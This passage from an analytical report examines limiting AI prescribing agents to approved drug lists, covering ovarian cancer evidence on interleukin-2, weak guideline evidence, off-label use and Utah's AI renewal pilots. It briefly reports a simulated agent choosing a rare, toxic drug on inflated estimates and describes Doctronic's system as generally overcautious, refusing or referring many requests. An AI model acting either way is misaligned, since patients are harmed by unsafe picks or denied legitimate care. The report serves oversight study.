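Researchers who tried the drug in ovarian cancer mostly gave it at much lower doses and delivered it into the abdomen, where the cancer tends to spread. Oncology NEWS International's *IP Interleukin-2 Shows Durable Responses in Ovarian Cancer* described lasting responses in an early trial that ran from 1987 to 1990. In *A phase II trial of intraperitoneal interleukin-2*, Vlad, Budiu and colleagues (2010) gave weekly infusions to 31 women whose cancer had resisted platinum. For a woman of average build, a single dose on the approved schedule is about 35 times as large as one of these infusions.

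Six of the 24 women whom Vlad and colleagues could assess responded (25%, confidence interval 11% to 45%). Median survival among all 31 women was 2.1 years, about twice what doctors usually expect in platinum-resistant disease. But the trial had no control group, and women fit enough for abdominal infusions and surgery might have lived longer than average anyway. *Immunotherapeutic approaches to ovarian cancer treatment* gives a median survival of 1.5 years for the women who did not respond, while more than half of the responders were still alive at the last count. Immortal time bias affects this comparison, because a woman counted as a responder only if she lived long enough for surgeons to confirm her response.

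Vlad and colleagues called the treatment generally well tolerated. However, Clark, Aghlara-Fotovat and colleagues (2025) report in *First-In-Human Trial of Encapsulated Cell-Based Protein Producers for Localized IL-2* that 45% of the women could not finish it because of adverse events, mainly problems with the abdominal catheter. Clark and colleagues tried to avoid the catheter by implanting capsules of cells that produce interleukin-2. One of their 14 patients had a partial response, but it lasted 29 days and a second scan did not confirm it.

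The best randomised evidence concerns nemvaleukin, an engineered variant of interleukin-2 related to aldesleukin. In an early group of 15 women who took it with the immunotherapy pembrolizumab, CancerNetwork reported a response rate of 28.6%. A randomised trial then compared the same pair of drugs with chemotherapy. Median survival was 10.1 months with the pair and 9.8 months with chemotherapy (Cortese, 2025, *Nemvaleukin/Pembrolizumab Yield No OS Improvement in Ovarian Cancer*), and the developer stopped the trial. The result does not settle the matter for aldesleukin, which is a different molecule, but it shows that a good response rate in 15 patients is weak evidence about survival.

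A restriction that kept the agent away from aldesleukin was therefore probably right, because the drug's harms were severe and well documented, and nobody had established that it benefited patients with ovarian cancer. A rarely used drug can have a well-understood safety record from other diseases, and a count of its uses in one dataset will not reflect that.

### Can clinicians catch the agent's mistakes?

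Researchers at Imperial College London have built simulated intensive-care cases in which an AI tool gives doctors both safe and unsafe advice. One unsafe recommendation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* is to sharply increase vasopressors for a septic patient whose blood pressure is already high and whose heart valves are infected and leaking. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports a pilot of six such cases, in which local doctors agreed with the designers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

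This suggests that doctors can recognise a bad dose of a drug they use every day, at least when asked to judge it. Both experiments used only fluids and vasopressors, so they cannot show whether doctors would do worse with an unfamiliar drug. Doctors probably would, because few oncologists could say offhand what dose of aldesleukin is too high.

Familiarity may also make a doctor less careful. An oncologist would probably question a recommendation of aldesleukin for newly diagnosed ovarian cancer, but might approve carboplatin, a standard treatment, at a dose slightly too high for the patient's kidneys. Restricting the agent to standard drugs removes the most conspicuous errors but leaves those that look normal, so clinicians still have to check doses and contraindications.

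### When one error reaches every patient

Suppose 50 doctors each treat 20 similar patients, and each doctor has a 5% chance of being wrong about which drug to use. On average, 50 of the 1,000 patients get the wrong drug. If one agent with the same 5% chance of being wrong treats all 1,000 under a single policy, the average is still 50, but either every patient gets the wrong drug or none do.

Repetition alone therefore does not increase the expected harm, but it makes a disaster more likely, and the damage then depends on how soon someone notices. Doctors know roughly how many patients on a standard drug should have a given reaction, so an excess stands out. If only four people have taken a drug, there is no normal rate to compare with, and many patients may be harmed before anyone is sure that the drug is responsible.

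However, a repeated error needs only one correction, and developers can look for it before any patient is involved. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Such tests can find dangerous uses of familiar drugs, which a list of permitted drugs would allow.

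### Weak evidence behind recommended drugs

Critics of guideline lists can point out that few recommendations rest on strong trials. *Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines* (2021) counted 1,818 recommendations in the 2019 NCCN guidelines for common cancers, including recommendations on staging and surveillance. Only 7% were in category 1, which requires high-level evidence, and 87% were in category 2A. The category 1 share had been 6% in 2010. It barely changed because, although the number of category 1 recommendations roughly doubled by 2019, the total number of recommendations grew almost as fast.

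Counts limited to treatment give similar results. *Levels of Evidence Supporting United States Guidelines in Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Treatment* found high-level evidence for 12 of NCCN's 153 treatment recommendations, or 8%. *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* found that 9.7% of the radiation therapy recommendations in the 2020 guidelines were category 1. A 2018 count, summarised in Healthcare Economist's *How good is the evidence underlying NCCN treatment guidelines* (2025), classed the evidence for 71.9% of 1,782 recommendations as low-level and found that 18.9% rested only on case reports or clinical experience.

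European guidelines use a different scale, so their figures are not directly comparable. *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation* reports that the share of recommendations with top-level evidence fell from 37% in the first versions to 30% in the current ones.

NCCN also recommends many drugs for uses that the FDA has not approved. Such uses made up 39% of the drug recommendations in an analysis described in MDedge's *Researchers question validity of NCCN guidelines*, and NCCN offered no data from a large randomised trial for 84% of them. NCCN's chief executive, Robert Carlson, replied in The Hospitalist that the guidelines cite more than 24,500 references and that experts evaluate every recommendation. *Level of evidence used in recommendations by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network* later re-examined the 44 disputed recommendations and found that 14 had since gained FDA approval,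 support from randomised trials or both. Another five had been within the FDA's approvals all along. That is a respectable record for early judgements, but the other 25 had neither kind of support.

These figures weaken the safety argument less than they weaken the claim that guideline drugs lengthen life. Doctors can learn a drug's common side effects and workable doses through long use, even if no trial has shown that it prolongs survival. An agent that picks a category 2A drug may give the patient little benefit, but it is less likely to cause unexpected harm.

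Restricting the agent to category 1 would not work well either. In the 2019 count, pancreatic and uterine cancer had no category 1 recommendations, so the agent would have had no drugs to choose from for those cancers. A designer could instead allow category 2A drugs and pull their estimated benefits more strongly towards the average.

### Drugs too new for the list

A frequency list drawn from the older histories behind the ovarian cancer simulator would probably miss PARP inhibitors as well as mirvetuximab. Lists of approved uses also lag behind the evidence. According to Herbrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Supporting Trial Evidence and Reimbursement for Off-Label Use*, a randomised trial showed in 2009 that trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, prolonged survival in some stomach cancers, but the FDA did not approve that use until a year later. Until then, patients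 could get it only off-label.

The Catalan Institute of Oncology has a committee that reviews every request to use a cancer drug outside its approved purpose or before approval. Fontanals, Esteve and colleagues (2023), in *Real‐world treatment outcomes of medicines used in special situations*, followed 2,092 such treatments requested between 2011 and 2020, 104 of them with PARP inhibitors. By May 2023, regulators had approved 74% of the uses and Spain had agreed to pay for them. A strict list of approved uses would have blocked all 2,092 treatments at the time of the request.

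Later approval does not prove that these patients benefited, and the study had no comparison group. Median survival was 41.6 months among the fittest patients and 5.9 months among the least fit, a gap large enough to hide most differences between drugs. The 74% also reflects requests that doctors made and a committee accepted. If an agent chose rare drugs because of inflated estimates, regulators would probably go on to approve a smaller share of its choices.

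Updating the list more often is the obvious remedy, and it works better when the list is based on guidelines than on how often drugs are prescribed. A guideline panel can add a drug soon after a convincing trial, but a list based on prescribing frequency can't include the drug until enough doctors have prescribed it.

### Patients with no standard treatment left

Women with platinum-resistant ovarian cancer have a median survival of about 12 months, according to Clark and colleagues, and each further line of treatment helps fewer of them. A list of standard drugs can run out for these patients, or contain only drugs that have already failed. If a drug has already failed, knowing its harms is a poor reason to give it again.

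Unusual treatments sometimes work in these circumstances. Danés, Agustí and colleagues (2014), in *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals*, found that many patients responded after several earlier treatments had failed, though there were some adverse effects and costs were high. *Off‐label prescribing of targeted anticancer therapy at a large pediatric cancer center* reports that the cancer disappeared in 80 of 544 courses of treatment, or 15%. Many of the children also received chemotherapy, but the figure was 12% among those who did not. Neither result comes from a randomised comparison, so some of these patients might have done as well on something else.

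However, doctors often request off-label treatment early rather than as a last resort. In Herbrand and colleagues' study of 3,046 Swiss cancer patients, 45% of 695 off-label requests were for first-line treatment and another 31% were for second-line. An exception limited to patients who have run out of options on the list would leave out most of these cases.

### Trials, expert review and research use

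If no drug on the list is suitable, the agent can stop and refer the patient to a clinical trial. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on whether an unusual drug helps, and the nemvaleukin trial showed this within a few hundred patients. But most combinations of drug and disease have no trial, and trials exclude many patients. Clark and colleagues accepted only women who were fit enough for at least light work and had received no more than five earlier lines of treatment. About a fifth of the Catalan treatments went to patients whom the fitness requirement alone would have excluded. Clark and colleagues' trial also ended early because its funding ran out.

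Expert review can serve people whom trials exclude, but its quality varies. The Catalan committee asks for the supporting evidence and the expected benefit, and it refused only 6% of requests. Swiss insurers, who decide case by case whether to pay, approved requests at nearly the same rate with randomised evidence of longer survival (79 of 117) as with no randomised evidence of benefit (162 of 246). Herbrand and colleagues found inconsistent decisions even within one insurer for the same use of the same drug.

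Review also has limited capacity. The Catalan requests concerned about 5% of the patients on drug treatment for cancer. An agent that recommended a rare drug for nearly every patient, like the one in the ovarian cancer simulation, would send the committee about twenty times as many cases. The committee can review exceptions only if the agent usually recommends drugs from a restricted list.

Researchers can also keep an unrestricted agent out of patient care and use it to suggest drugs worth studying. This prevents direct harm as long as nobody acts on a suggestion outside a trial, but it doesn't help patients who need treatment now. The suggestions also need heavy screening beyond the agent's own ranking. For example, the simulated agent favoured aldesleukin, but a literature search would have shown that doctors began testing it in ovarian cancer in the 1980s.

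## AI prescribers that work from a fixed drug list

AI systems in Utah already authorise prescriptions, and each is limited to a state-approved list of drugs. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI can renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health can write new ones for acne. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of AI Policy and the division that licenses doctors can agree not to enforce that rule against a particular company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions.

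As the state describes them, none of these systems is a reinforcement-learning agent. The contract with Doctronic, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes a "multi-agent AI system", which usually means several AI programs working together, and does not mention reinforcement learning. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in later training, but its system is supposed to decide by applying clinical guidelines rather than estimating which treatment will earn the most reward.

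A renewal system doesn't choose between drugs, because a clinician has already picked one. If a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, the system can renew it, refuse, or pass her request to a doctor. An inflated estimate therefore can't lead the system to choose a rare drug. The list only determines which requests the system may handle. Nolla's system does select a treatment, so it is closer to the restricted agents in the research.

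### Renewals of common drugs

Doctronic's original list has 192 entries, including statins, inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The company set out to cover the medications most commonly prescribed in Utah, and people screened them for low abuse potential and an established safety record. The list leaves out insulin and warfarin, two common drugs whose doses doctors adjust after repeated measurements, but the contract doesn't give a reason.

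The contract excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and any change to a patient's treatment. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that painkillers, injectable drugs and ADHD drugs were also excluded. The list includes ibuprofen and naproxen, so "painkillers" probably meant opioids.

Utah later removed two common drugs from the list, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One was butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills that can cause dependence, and the other was flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself trigger dangerous rhythms. The office doesn't explain the removals, but it is generally less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do serious harm or be hard to undo.

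Legion's system renews psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. The Utah Office of AI Policy bars it from renewing controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and from changing doses. The system must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must also be stable and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, so a patient who has just left a psychiatric hospital can't use the service even if her antidepressant is on the list.

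August's pilot had not begun by October 8, 2026. It is subject to the state's common rules for renewals, which exclude controlled substances and require a doctor to order any new drug or change of dose. Each company has its own list, and the lists range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's system examines photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, then selects from treatment plans that people approved in advance. The company says the system cannot improvise a treatment, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

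The permitted drugs are first-line treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system may not prescribe oral drugs that act on the whole body, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the treatment. The Utah Office of AI Policy justifies these limits on the grounds that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one.

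Nolla cannot add drugs to the list on its own. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may offer only the services in its approved proposal, and every party must sign any amendment.

### Doctors' review comes in stages

| Company | Doctors review before sending | Doctors review afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
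| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Daily, up to 500 patients | Weekly sample |

Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 patients in total. The state now counts prescriptions in each medication group separately, and its office must approve each move to the next stage. This change is sensible because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure drugs are poor evidence about blood thinners. The original list has nine drug classes. If these are the groups, doctors must check 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can move on.

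Legion must also agree with doctors on more than 98% of requests in the first stage (at most four disagreements in 250) and more than 99% in the second (at most nine in 1,000).

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The figures in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology, which says one physician approves each early prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy says two independent physicians approve each one, and that weekly and then monthly reviews follow. The office requires at least 95% agreement, and no missed case that the system should have blocked, before the early approvals end.

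These stages did not satisfy Utah's medical licensing board. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that they objected to automatic renewal of drugs that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal then. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), offers the board a chance to review the pilot's data but not a veto.

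### Errors that a drug list does not prevent

A list controls which drug a patient can get. Doctronic needs separate checks for almost everything else that can go wrong with a prescription.

| Error | Does the list prevent it? | Doctronic's other checks |
|---|---|---|
| A drug outside the approved range | Yes | None needed |
| Wrong patient | No | Proof of identity, matched to the name on the label |
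| Out-of-date drug or dose | No | Photograph of the label and a search of prescription records |
| Dangerous combination of drugs | No | Review of the patient's other medicines and supplements |
| Wrong diagnosis | No | Questions about the condition the drug is for |
| A drug that no longer works or suits the patient | No | Questions about symptoms, side effects and recent tests |

Doctronic's original list includes sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, for chest pain. Together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Each is acceptable alone, so a list that approves drugs individually cannot exclude the combination. The system has to find out whether the patient takes both, and a man who got one of them from a friend or an online seller may not mention it.

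Other checks need a measurement that the system cannot make. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril. The patient may feel well even though her blood pressure is far too high.

The ban on changing doses prevents the system from introducing a dosing error, but a dose that suited the patient two years ago may be too high now that her kidneys work less well. The system can only refer her, and only if it detects the problem. Easy renewals could also worsen the inertia seen in the Singapore diabetes clinics, where doctors often left treatment unchanged despite high blood sugar.

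Diagnosis matters more in Nolla's pilot because no doctor has seen the patient first. The short drug list limits the harm from some misdiagnoses. If the system mistakes another rash for acne, the patient gets a cream that may irritate her skin rather than a drug that could harm her liver or a pregnancy. But the list doesn't protect her if the mark on her face is a skin cancer and the prescription delays a visit to a dermatologist.

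An AI and a clinician can agree on treatment even when they disagree on diagnosis. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cites its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI and the clinician agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases but on the leading diagnosis in only 81%. In at least 18% of cases, therefore, they agreed on the treatment plan but not on the leading diagnosis. Nolla's claim that clinicians accept more than 96% of its recommendations also concerns treatment. Nolla has only a few creams to choose from, which makes agreement easier to reach than it would be with a full pharmacy.

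### Early results

Most of the reported results concern Doctronic. Between January and September 2026, it received 2,317 renewal requests and its AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The rest might have involved drugs off the list, failed identity checks, referrals to doctors or patients who gave up. The totals do not separate these reasons, which have very different implications.

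Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors approve renewals. If doctors would approve 97 of every 100 requests, a system that approved every request would also score 97%, but it would miss every patient who should have been refused. The contract requires Doctronic to report approvals and refusals separately, which would reveal a system that never refused.

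Doctronic's system seems to err in the other direction. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, describes the system as generally overcautious and reports that doctors agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better comparison than the raw 97%, since no system can match every doctor when doctors disagree. But two doctors can still miss the same problem, particularly if both see only the answers that the AI collected.

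The absence of adverse events is weak evidence at this scale. At the rate the Quebec study found for approved uses, 600 renewals of 90 days each would produce about two adverse events. The expected number is probably lower, because patients renewing a drug have already tolerated it and many of Doctronic's renewals may have been for 30 days. Zero events would therefore be unsurprising even if the system added some risk. The company also has to report only the harms it learns of.

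Early reviews by doctors have the same statistical limit. If they find no serious errors among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. If they find none among the first 250, it could still be as high as just over 1%.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of Doctronic's service. The company rated the cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

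### What the short lists cost is still unmeasured

The pilots can show whether doctors accept the AI's decisions and, with enough patients, whether serious harm is common. As the state describes them, they have no comparison group in which the same AI works from a longer list, so they cannot show how much better patients would have done if the AI had been able to choose from more drugs.

A longer list would mainly let Doctronic handle more requests. The current list therefore disadvantages people who wait for an appointment or run out of a drug while they look for a doctor. Comparing their missed doses with those of patients whose drugs are on the list would give a rough estimate of the effect, though the two groups take different drugs for different illnesses.

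Nolla's list could have a more direct effect on health. Some adults whose acne is not too severe for Nolla might do better with an oral drug. Nolla could randomly assign eligible patients to its present list or to one that adds oral treatments, with a doctor approving every prescription in both groups, and compare their skin and side effects after three months. A simpler first step would be to record what the system would have chosen from the longer list without acting on it. If its choice rarely changed, the restriction would be doing these patients little harm, at least as measured by the system's own choices. If it often changed, the randomised comparison would be worth running.
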